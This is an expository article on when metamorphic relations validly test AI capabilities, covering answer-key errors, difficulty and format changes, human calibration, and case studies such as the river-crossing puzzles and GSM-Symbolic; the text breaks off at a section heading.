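# Validity conditions for metamorphic relations in AI capability testing

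## What is a metamorphic relation, and what must it preserve?

Metamorphic testing checks a system by comparing its answers to related questions. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by software engineering researchers. AI evaluators now use it to check whether a model has the ability that its test scores suggest. Each test relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule stating how the answers to two or more questions should be related. For instance, renaming the people in an arithmetic problem should not change the answer. A model that solves the original but fails the renamed version violates the relation, though how much this reveals about its ability depends on what else the renaming changed.

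Such tests are needed because developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the model worked out the answers, and it may not have done so if its training data contained test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case. The researchers gave Baidu's language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next problems in the test set word for word, with their reference solutions and even a spelling mistake from the original. In all, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark. Its score was 100, but fell to 3.66 when the researchers counted every reproduced problem as wrong. The model might have solved some of those problems unaided, so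 3.66 is a lower bound, but the original score is almost no evidence of ability.

A model can also score well by using shortcuts, which are surface patterns that happen to go with the right answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that high accuracy on a grammar test does not establish grammatical competence unless the testers have controlled for shallow heuristics. It is hard to check whether a model saw the test questions in training, because many developers do not release their training data and a search for verbatim copies misses paraphrases. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link between models' exposure to benchmarks and their robustness to altered questions. Because exposure is hard to check, the paper treats this result as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not as proof that the models had never seen the questions.

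Testers change benchmark questions to check whether models depend on having seen the originals. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gave six models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, reworded to be more indirect. Average accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 20 percentage points in each. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar test with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had changed, with reference solutions and tests updated to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, which the paper takes as a sign that models overfit to familiar tasks. That may well be right, but an indirect question can also be harder to understand, and a new requirement can make a program harder to write. Either would lower the score of a solver who had never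 seen the originals.

### The two halves of a relation

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the target function, one that involves at least two inputs and their outputs. Most relations take the form of an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ is the source item (the original test question), x₂ is the variant (the changed question made from it), and f gives the correct answer to each. The input relation Rᵢ is how the two questions are connected, and the output relation Rₒ is how their correct answers must then compare. The tester replaces the correct answers with the system's own, P(x₁) and P(x₂), and checks whether Rₒ still holds.

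Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking a single result could mean listing every possible path. But swapping the start and the end must leave the length unchanged, so a tester who gets two different lengths knows the program is faulty without knowing the true length. This was a large part of the method's appeal, since many programs have no practical "oracle", or way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Benchmark testers usually do have the answers, and use relations to separate ability from recall. They can therefore check whether two answers agree and also compute the drop, which is accuracy on the source items minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points.

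Some metamorphic relations require the answer to stay the same, as when a question is paraphrased, and others require a definite change. For example, sin(−x) must equal −sin(x). In Terragni's language example, swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation should flip the relation that the system reports. New numbers in an arithmetic problem also change the answer in a definite way, because the tester can calculate the new one. For testing, a change is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same or can be calculated. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and found that equivalence was the most common output relation and difference the second most common. A relation that requires only a different answer, for example after "not" is added, is a fairly weak test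 because a different wrong answer satisfies it as well as the right one does.

### Exact relations and judged ones

For any number x, the square of x equals the square of −x. The input relation (negate x) and the output relation (the results are equal) are both exact. Cho and colleagues observe that if a correct program seems to violate such a rule, the rule is misstated.

A paraphrase relation has no such precision. Whether x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can go wrong in ordinary ways. In the same study, a routine for adding typing errors turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a reader could fairly decline to answer. Synonyms cause subtler problems. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose as a reasonable relation that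 changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not alter a verdict of positive, neutral or negative. The change should alter a score on a graded scale, though; Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score. Whether this kind of edit is valid therefore depends on the answers the test allows. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), mathematical optimisation is a rare domain where theory supplies provably valid relations; elsewhere people guess them, mine them from data or crowd-source them.

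One kind of error is a false alarm, a violation caused by a mistake in the relation or the scoring rather than a fault in the system. Scoring alone can cause one. If a model is asked twice how Charles I and Charles II were related, it may answer "son" the first time and "successor" the second. Both answers are correct, but a program that compares the two words will report a failure. When Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of violations by hand, they judged only 62% to be real faults.

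A false pass occurs when a system satisfies the relation but lacks the ability being tested. The usual cause is consistent error, since a model that gets a question wrong will often get its paraphrase wrong in the same way. In about 27% of the test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held although the answer to the source item was wrong according to the dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because one task, at 57%, allows several right answers while the dataset lists only one, but the rate on the other three tasks was still between 13% and 23%. Memorisation can also cause false passes. Zheng and colleagues warn that a variant may resemble a known item closely enough on the surface for the model to recall the answer. A violation therefore suggests a fault, assuming the relation is correct, but the absence of violations guarantees nothing, as *Exploring a Test Data-Driven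 Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) notes.

### From a violated relation to a missing ability

The inference that testers want to draw has a simple form:

1. A system that has the ability would satisfy the relation.
2. This system does not satisfy it.
3. Therefore this system lacks the ability.

The argument's form is valid, so any weakness must lie in the premises, and the argument depends mostly on the first. In ordinary software testing, that premise is easy to justify. A correct program computes f, and f has the property, so a program that violates the property is not correct. *Gimitest* (2026), which applies the method to software that learns by trial and reward, writes this as Rᵢ(x, y) ∧ ¬Rₒ(P(x), P(y)) ⇒ ¬correct(P). But "not correct" here means only that at least one answer is wrong. "Lacks the ability" is a much stronger claim, because people who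 can multiply still make mistakes.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that neither a single success nor a single failure settles whether a system has a capacity. Results from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models elementary questions in families of four close variants, support this. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when credit required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, the same five could solve every family. They seem to have the abilities tested, but they did not use them reliably.

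The first premise must therefore be that a system with the ability would succeed on the variants about as often as on the source items. This is plausible only under four conditions. The tester must know the correct answer to the variant. The variant must be no more difficult than the source item, meaning that a solver with the tested ability is as likely to succeed on it. It must make no extra demand, meaning that it requires no skill that is both unnecessary for the source item and outside what the test is meant to measure. Its format must also be as familiar to the system as the source item's.

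Software testers need only the first of these. If the correct answer is certain, a wrong answer is a fault, however hard or strangely written the question was. Capability testers also need the other three because they want to identify which ability is missing.

Developmental psychologists have long known that a child may fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) applies this idea to AI by comparing two ways of testing word prediction. One measures the probabilities that the model assigns to words. The other asks the model for a prediction, so the model must also understand a question about language. This extra demand affects less capable models more, as extra demands do with younger children. It can therefore widen the gap between two models as well as lower both scores. *Anthropocentric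 bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a similar dispute over analogy puzzles. Some researchers took lower scores on variants of the puzzles as evidence that models cannot reason by analogy, and others replied that the variants also required counting.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often pieces of words or numbers, so two spellings that look alike to a reader may become quite different sequences of tokens. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the instructions and the question. Testers often include worked examples in the prompt to show what kind of answer they want, which is called few-shot prompting. They may also let the model write out its steps, or chain of thought, before its final answer, which tends to help with arithmetic and other reasoning. All of these affect scores, so Cho and colleagues hold the instructions fixed and change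 only the text the model has to work on.

### One problem, four broken conditions

A metamorphic relation can meet one condition and fail another. Suppose the tested ability is to work out what arithmetic a short story calls for and then do it.

| Version | Wording | Correct answer | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source item | Mira buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each. She gives 5 of them to her brother. How many of the pencils does she have now? | 19 | none |
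| Variant A | As the source item, but she "lends" 5 of them to her brother. | 19 or 24 | known answer |
| Variant B | As the source item, but with 47 boxes, 68 pencils in each, and 589 given away. | 2,607 | equal difficulty |
| Variant C | As the source item, but with "as many pencils in each as an insect has legs". | 19 | no extra demand |
| Variant D | Pencils. In: 4 boxes of 6. Out: 5. Balance: ? | 19 | equally familiar format |

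In variant A, Mira has 19 pencils with her but owns 24. If the tester keeps 19 as the answer key, the test wrongly marks a system that says 24 as incorrect. In the other three variants, a wrong answer is a real error, but the tester can draw the wrong conclusion about its cause. A system that fails B may understand the story and slip in the long multiplication. One that fails C may not know that insects have six legs. The tester can check this with a control item, a question that tests only the suspected extra demand, such as "How many legs does an insect have?" Variant D would look normal to a bookkeeper but odd to a child who has met only story problems. Familiarity depends on the solver's history as much as on the text, and for a language model that history is its training data.

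The classification also depends on how the tester defines the ability. If the test measured only whether the model chooses the right operations, the long multiplication in B would count as an extra demand rather than greater difficulty. Unless testers specify in advance what the items measure, they cannot tell which condition a variant breaks.

### People as a check on all four

One way to find such flaws is to give both versions to people and compare their results, which is called human calibration. If people split between 19 and 24, the answer is not settled. If they solve the source item but struggle with B, C or D, something besides the tested ability has changed. If their drop is as large as the model's, the first premise of the argument fails for people, whose ability is not in doubt, so there is little reason to rely on it for the model. Human calibration gives evidence about all four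 conditions, but it is not a fifth condition, because it measures solvers rather than what the text preserves.

It also replaces an unrealistic standard, since people do not satisfy these relations perfectly either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on questions about values, people agree across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested agree 100% of the time. On a survey question about attention to politics, reversing the order of the options lowered the share of people choosing the first category by 4.4 points. These questions have no correct answer, so the figures don't measure ability, but they are evidence against treating every inconsistency as a defect.

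Comparing people with models is fair only if both face similar demands. Human participants often get instructions and practice trials, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, while models get only the question. Some demands also fall only on models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* cautions that a task that is trivial for people may not be for a language model. For example, putting a space between all the letters of a word problem would slow most readers down a little, but it would replace nearly every token in a model's input.

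## How can one check that the correct answer is still correct?

The answer key for a variant is usually a prediction that the old answer still holds or that a formula gives the new one. If the prediction is wrong, the test marks correct answers as errors. Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly in either version, and that a share *e* of the variants have a wrong key. The model loses credit for its correct answers to those variants, so its score drops by about *a* × *e* even though its ability is the same on both versions. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time appears to drop by 4.9 percentage points, while one that is right half the time appears to drop by only 2.5. Wrong keys therefore distort the scores of the strongest models most. For a perfect model, every violation of the relation would be a false alarm caused by a wrong key.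 A model that misses the change in a question can gain, because a key that wrongly keeps the old answer gives it credit for repeating that answer.

### What a large audit found

The study by Cho and colleagues gives an idea of how common such errors are. They implemented 36 of the 191 relations they had collected and applied them to four language tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. Ordinary programs made the simple changes, such as typing errors. A language model, Hermes 2, made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, and they did only preliminary checks of its output. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 itself, all of which newer models have long overtaken.

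On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation, but the rate for individual metamorphic relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping two entities and checking for the opposite relation between them. That task can have several correct answers, so part of the 80% is probably due to the scoring.

The figure of 62% real faults comes from 967 violations (the paper's introduction gives 937) that three of the authors examined by hand. They drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, so that relations with many violations would not dominate the sample. The 62% is therefore an average over kinds of test, and multiplying it by the 18% does not give the models' true fault rate. The three authors divided the cases among themselves and do not report how often two of them would have agreed on a verdict. The result is not unusual, though,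 since earlier studies of language software that the paper lists for comparison reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%.

They sorted the false alarms by cause:

| Cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Input change | The change altered the question too much, or too little where the answer was supposed to differ |
| Answer comparison | The scoring program misjudged whether two answers agreed |
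| "Unknown" answers | The program did not recognise two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as equivalent |
| Several right answers | The model named two different relations, such as "son" and "successor", and both were correct |
| Other | The model returned nothing, for example, or the relation made no sense for the question |

Bad input changes were the most common cause of false alarms. One example is the question about the "apitpul" of Chile. The relation still requires the old answer, so a model that sensibly asks what the word means will violate it. Scoring errors depended more on the task. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from failing to match "unknown" with a similar reply, and in the task of naming relations, 24% came from questions with several valid answers.

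A failure that recurs every time a test is repeated is not necessarily a real fault. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times with exactly the same texts. Only 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad input change and between 0% and 11% of those caused by the answer comparison. A garbled question is garbled on every run, while a model's own mistakes come and go with the randomness in its output. False alarms from the answer comparison rarely recurred every time because a slightly different wording was often enough to satisfy the scoring program. Keeping only the failures that recurred every time would therefore discard most of the real faults and keep many of the false alarms from bad input changes.

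The same study also compared the relations with the answers in the original datasets. In about 53% of tests, the relation held and the model answered the source item correctly, and in about 10% both checks failed. Besides the 27% in which the relation held despite a wrong answer to the source item, there were about 11% in which the model answered the source item correctly but violated the relation. In these cases, a wrong key can cause a correct answer to the variant to be counted as a failure. The datasets contain answers only for the source items, so they don't establish whether the model failed on the variant or the variant had a different correct answer.

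### Recomputing the answer

The safest check is to work out the variant's answer from scratch. For arithmetic, testers can write a template, which is a question with blanks for the numbers and a formula for the answer. For the story about Mira's pencils, the formula would be boxes × pencils − pencils given away, and a program could fill in new numbers and calculate thousands of correct answers without arithmetic mistakes.

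The program cannot detect when a question has stopped making sense. If Mira has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 30, the formula returns −6, and a model is scored as correct only if it says she has minus six pencils left. The template therefore needs limits on the numbers as well as a formula. An error in the formula is worse than an occasional slip in a handwritten key, because it makes the expected answer to every variant of that question wrong in the same way, and the resulting failures look systematic.

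A solver, a program that finds the answer to a formally stated problem, has a similar limitation. It can prove that 24 − 5 = 19, but it cannot determine whether a person who "lends" five pencils still has them. Recomputing the answer checks only the solution to the formal problem, so somebody still has to check that the formal problem matches the wording.

### Asking people

When testers cannot compute whether the correct answer has changed, they can ask people. An influential early audit, *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), examined four popular methods for changing words in test sentences. Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 variants, and the language software of the time reportedly failed on 3,262 of them. They then asked three crowd workers each question about 500 of the reported failures. By the workers' majority verdict, 44% were false alarms. For example, one method changed the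 film review "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork" but kept "negative" as the correct answer, so the test marked a program wrong for calling the new review positive.

The workers rated whether the two texts had the same meaning, and they also did the task themselves, for instance by saying whether the review was positive. They rated 71% of the variants as changed in meaning, but the correct label had changed for only 44%. For example, replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in a review of a nice film changes the meaning but not the reviewer's opinion of the film. Having people solve the variant is therefore a better way to check the answer key than having them compare the variant with the original. Hiding the expected answer also helps, since a reader who knows it may find a way to make it fit. This is especially important for added sentences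 that the tester believes to be irrelevant, because a reader may reasonably take them into account.

The 44% is the share of wrong keys among the reported failures inspected, not among all variants. Both Huang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues inspected only reported failures, which include any correct answers marked wrong because the key was wrong. Their samples leave out variants with a wrong key that the program passed by giving the old answer. An audit meant to correct a model's score has to include variants the model passed.

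Whether to trust the auditors is a separate matter, and the usual evidence is how often they agree when they work independently. Raw agreement can be misleading here. Suppose that two auditors check 100 variants, that each rejects 10, and that they give the same verdict on 84. This sounds like a good result. But they jointly reject only 2 variants, and two people who each rejected 10 at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, corrects for this:

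κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when auditors agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. In the example it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, so the audit has hardly identified the bad variants.

A high kappa shows that the auditors agree, but not that they are correct, since three people can easily make the same mistake on a difficult mathematics question. Low agreement on a single variant can mean that the question is ambiguous. If two auditors say that Mira has 19 pencils and a third says 24, a majority vote sets the key to 19 and hides the fact that both answers are defensible. Dropping or rewording such a variant is usually better than settling it by vote.

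### Similarity scores

Human checking is slow and expensive, so many testers use a program to compare the texts. The program turns each word or sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The result, the cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. Testers choose a threshold and keep only the variants that score above it.

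Embedding similarity can miss a change in meaning, because words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings even when they are opposites. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between "reject" and "accept", and of 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack". Replacing one with the other can reverse a verdict or make a statement about the wrong person. Comparing the embeddings of whole sentences has the same problem, because the many unchanged words outweigh the changed one. A synonym can also be wrong in context. One method replaced "charged" with "indicted", its synonym in the legal sense, and produced a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in "after 100% indicted".

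Huang and colleagues responded by building AEON, a tool that gives extra weight to a window of about five words or word pieces around each change. This reduced the share of false alarms among the variants AEON selected, but only from 44% to 26.2%. They also had to set a separate threshold for each task, because an edit that preserves the correct answer to one question can change the answer to another. No threshold would help with an answer option such as "both A and B", which can become false when a tester reorders the options, even though its wording stays the same.

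Similarity scores can also compare a model's two answers, as Cho and colleagues did for tasks with free-form replies. They counted answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent and those scoring below 0.4 as different. They chose the thresholds at which 75% of the true violations in a trial sample remained, so the other quarter went undetected by design. Terragni, one of the study's authors, says that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the oracle, so it needs testing like any other part.

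### Language models as auditors

Unlike a similarity score, a language model can take context into account. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used one to check seven rewrites of each test question. For mathematics problems, the rewrites included a dialogue, an outline with headings and a Chinese translation. The model received the original and the rewrite and had to reply YES or NO to whether they were logically equivalent. The instructions required a NO if any value, unit or option label had changed, if the rewrite contained a hint, or if it was merely a copy. For MMLU questions, the instructions only required the model to judge whether the two items were equivalent. The paper reports no human check of the verdicts.

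One of its examples happens to allow an exact check. The problem states that a complex number z satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31 and asks for z + 6/z. If x is the real part of z, the equation can be rearranged to

(|z|² − 6)² + 4(x + 1)² = 0

Neither square can be negative, so both are zero, which gives |z|² = 6 and x = −1. Then 6/z is the complex conjugate of z, and the sum is 2x = −2. Any rewrite that keeps the equation, the question and the options has the same answer, whatever its layout. The model Qwen3-8B chose −2 in the original but in only two of the seven rewrites. Its wrong choices in three others are real errors. In the remaining two, the dialogue and the Chinese translation, the scoring program found no readable answer. Bao and colleagues count a missing answer as inconsistent, but the model may have answered in a form that the program did not recognise.

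Most questions do not come with such a proof, which makes the auditor's mistakes hard to see. An auditor that could not solve the problem may miss a change that alters the answer. It may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the variant, particularly if they are the same model, and agreement between two models with similar training is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. Testers can measure this risk by planting variants whose answers they have deliberately changed, for example by deleting a "not", and counting how many the auditor catches. They can also have people solve a random sample of the variants it approved.

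### Code that is supposed to behave the same

Checking that a change preserves meaning seems easier for programs than for sentences, since two programs either behave alike or do not. Testers use this when they evaluate how well models understand code. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) describes typical changes to Python programs, such as swapping the branches of an if-else statement and negating the condition, or rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop.

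Even these changes are safe only under certain conditions. Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop, for example, often means adding a line that increases a counter, because a "while" loop does not move to the next item automatically. If that line is placed at the end of the loop, a "continue" statement, which skips the rest of the current round, will skip it too, so the counter will stop advancing and the program will run forever. A model that predicts the original output for the new program would then be wrong but scored as correct.

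*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined how well such changes work outside the studies that introduced them. It found 94 changes in 28 publications, 9 of which had not shared their code. It then looked at four publications in detail, re-implemented 16 changes, and confirmed that these preserved behaviour by inspecting up to 20 results of each. This evidence is useful but limited, because a change that breaks one program in ten would still pass a check of 20 programs about 12% of the time. The paper also warns against reusing a change on new material. For instance, a renaming routine from one earlier study did not allow for the assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) in some functions of the paper's dataset. Even a change that preserves a program's behaviour can change the correct answer. Renaming the variables doesn't affect the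 output, but it may well alter the answer to who wrote the program.

Under the strict definition in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), a changed program must return the same value or raise the same error as the original on every possible input, have the same side effects, and stop whenever the original stops. No procedure can decide this for all programs, so in practice the authors accept a change if every test in the project's suite gives the same result as before. This is a sensible compromise, though a test suite covers only the inputs its writers thought of. If the same tests later grade an AI agent's work, an untested difference will rarely affect the grade, but it could still mislead an agent that reads the code. The authors also add decoys, pieces of code that never run but turn up when the agent searches for a keyword.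 Decoys do not change the program's behaviour, so the correct answer is still known, but they make the agent's search harder, so the condition of equal difficulty may not hold.

### The river crossing that could not be solved

In the best-known case of a faulty answer key, the variants had no correct answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step while, in their view, preserving the core logic. The models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

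In one of the puzzles, N actors and their N agents want to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for larger groups. The implied metamorphic relation is that a model that can plan a crossing for a small group should also produce a valid plan for a larger one.

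That relation assumes that a valid plan exists. When the boat holds two or three people, N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if N ≤ 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs across. With six or more, every possible plan breaks a rule. The scoring program simulated each proposed plan trip by trip and rejected it at the first illegal move. This is a sound way to check a plan, but it could not reveal that no valid plan existed. In that case the program rejects every plan, and the result looks exactly like a failure to reason. The prompt also asked how the group should cross and required a list of moves, so a model that recognised the puzzle as impossible could not earn credit by saying so.

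Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the impossible puzzles in the same month. He also objected to the results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, because listing every move for a large stack may exceed a model's output limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, acknowledged the study's rigour but likewise argued that features of the experiment confounded its conclusion.

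An exhaustive search would have shown beforehand that the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs has no solution. The 12 people and the boat can each be on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A computer can check every legal trip between them almost instantly.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had the most trouble with four and five pairs when it held three. With four seats, two complete pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and that same pair can then escort the next one over. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, so no rule is broken. Repeating this pattern takes 2N − 3 trips for N pairs, or 197 for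 100 pairs. Enlarging the boat therefore made the large puzzles solvable but also changed their difficulty. They are long but easy, and solving them is not evidence that the model could handle a harder version of the small ones.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the river-crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argue that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They also say their main finding stands because most models already collapse at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 trips. They are right that an illegal plan for a solvable puzzle is a real error, regardless of what happened with six pairs. But the remaining evidence is much more limited, because it covers only two to five pairs and the boat grows from two seats to three within that range, so size is not the only variable. Dellibarda Varela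 and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles that used a two-seat boat. The collapse at three pairs therefore seems specific to the models Apple tested, rather than true of reasoning models in general.

The objection about impossible puzzles does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved in 2ⁿ − 1 moves for any number of disks n. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the concern about output length by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

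Later studies of the river crossing have taken different precautions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that simulates every trip to catch plans that sound right but break a rule along the way. Like Apple's simulator, this program can check a given plan but cannot determine whether a puzzle has a solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) established which combinations of group and boat size were solvable before testing any model, and found the same limits of three pairs for a two-seat boat and five pairs for a three-seat boat.

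## Is a problem with new names and numbers equally hard?

Two problems can have the same logical structure and still differ greatly in difficulty. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s and 1980s with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi. With three disks and three pegs, the puzzle has 27 arrangements, and its rules determine which of them are one move apart. Hayes and Simon wrote stories about monsters and globes with the same 27 arrangements, connected in the same way. In "Monster Move", three monsters pass globes to one another, so the globes act as the disks and the monsters as the pegs. In "Monster Change", each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size, so the monsters act as the disks and the three sizes as the pegs.

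Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) found in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) had tested a wider range of versions of the puzzle, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. All the versions had the same number of possible moves and the same shortest solution length, so neither can explain the differences in solving time.

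Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the extra difficulty of Monster Change to memory. To check a move, people must imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another globe, so they have to hold one more thing in mind than in Monster Move. The extra load per move is small, but it stops people from planning even two moves ahead. They make slow, unplanned moves until they have learned the rules well, and then finish quickly, at about the same speed in every version. The medium also affects difficulty. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who moved objects on a screen solved the monster-change puzzle in half the time of people who used paper and pencil. Proving that a variant has the same structure as the source item therefore does not show that the change preserves difficulty.

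### Radicals and incidentals

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure ability, call a feature of a question a radical if changing it changes the difficulty, and an incidental if not. In the problem about Mira's pencils, the number of steps is surely a radical and Mira's name is probably an incidental. The distinction matters when generating many versions of an exam question from one template, because all candidates should face the same difficulty.

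Item writers settle which is which by experiment. They give people questions that differ in known ways and fit a statistical model to the results. A common choice is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where b = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. Each q is a feature, such as the number of steps or digits, and each weight w is the estimated effect of that feature on difficulty. A feature with a weight near zero is an incidental. If questions with the same radicals still differ in difficulty, the item writers have missed a radical. The weights apply only to the kind of solver tested, since three-digit numbers make a question harder for most eight-year-olds but hardly affect an adult with a calculator.

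The formula also shows why a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of added difficulty. If θ is three units above b, the solver succeeds 95% of the time. Raising b by one unit at a time lowers this to 88%, then 73%, then 50%. Each step adds the same amount of difficulty, but the drops grow from 7 to 15 to 23 percentage points.

### The 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to treat names and numbers as incidental. GSM8K, the benchmark it builds on, has more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers.

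They checked the answer key carefully. Each template had conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number, and a program confirmed that the original values met those conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers read ten random variants per template and, after the experiment, rechecked every question that fewer than two models had solved. These checks all concern whether the answers are right. For difficulty, the researchers relied on choosing numbers close to those in the original questions.

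Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt and a chain of thought. On the source items, 21 of the 25 scored above the middle of their range of scores on the variants, often by more than one standard deviation. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0% on the source items to 79.1% on the variants, and Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The strongest models hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. New names alone made little difference to average accuracy, while new numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the source items had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

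Part of their argument rests on variants that are openly harder. One source item asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, which comes to $31. A first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, for a total of $24, and a second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, for a total of $18. Phi-3-medium's accuracy fell from 82.5% on the ordinary variants to 75.8% with one added clause and 53.1% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the accelerating decline as a sign that models do not reason formally. But the psychometric formula predicts an accelerating decline for any solver who starts well above 50%, schoolchildren included, so this pattern is weak evidence about how the models work. (A separate part of the study added irrelevant statements, a different kind of change.)

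### The arithmetic check

In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues try to answer the objection that the new numbers were simply harder to calculate with. They report that they had to widen the number ranges slightly, because many values failed the conditions and they needed 50 valid variants per template, so more of the answers had three digits and fewer had one or two. They asked two models, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, bare questions such as "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 cases for each operation and number length. Both models were almost perfect at adding and subtracting numbers of up to four digits, and very accurate at multiplication and division.

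They also extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and checked them. The model got 98.9% of the equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference adds up because a solution usually contains several equations, and one slip can spoil the answer. If a solution has four equations and the slips are independent, all four are right 95.7% of the time at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. That is a drop of 2.3 points from arithmetic alone, compared with a total drop of 7.9. The check therefore supports the claim that arithmetic is not the main cause for this model, but arithmetic could still account for a sizeable part of the drop. The result is also little evidence about weaker models such as Phi-2, whose drop was larger and whose arithmetic they did not test.

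### What the new numbers changed

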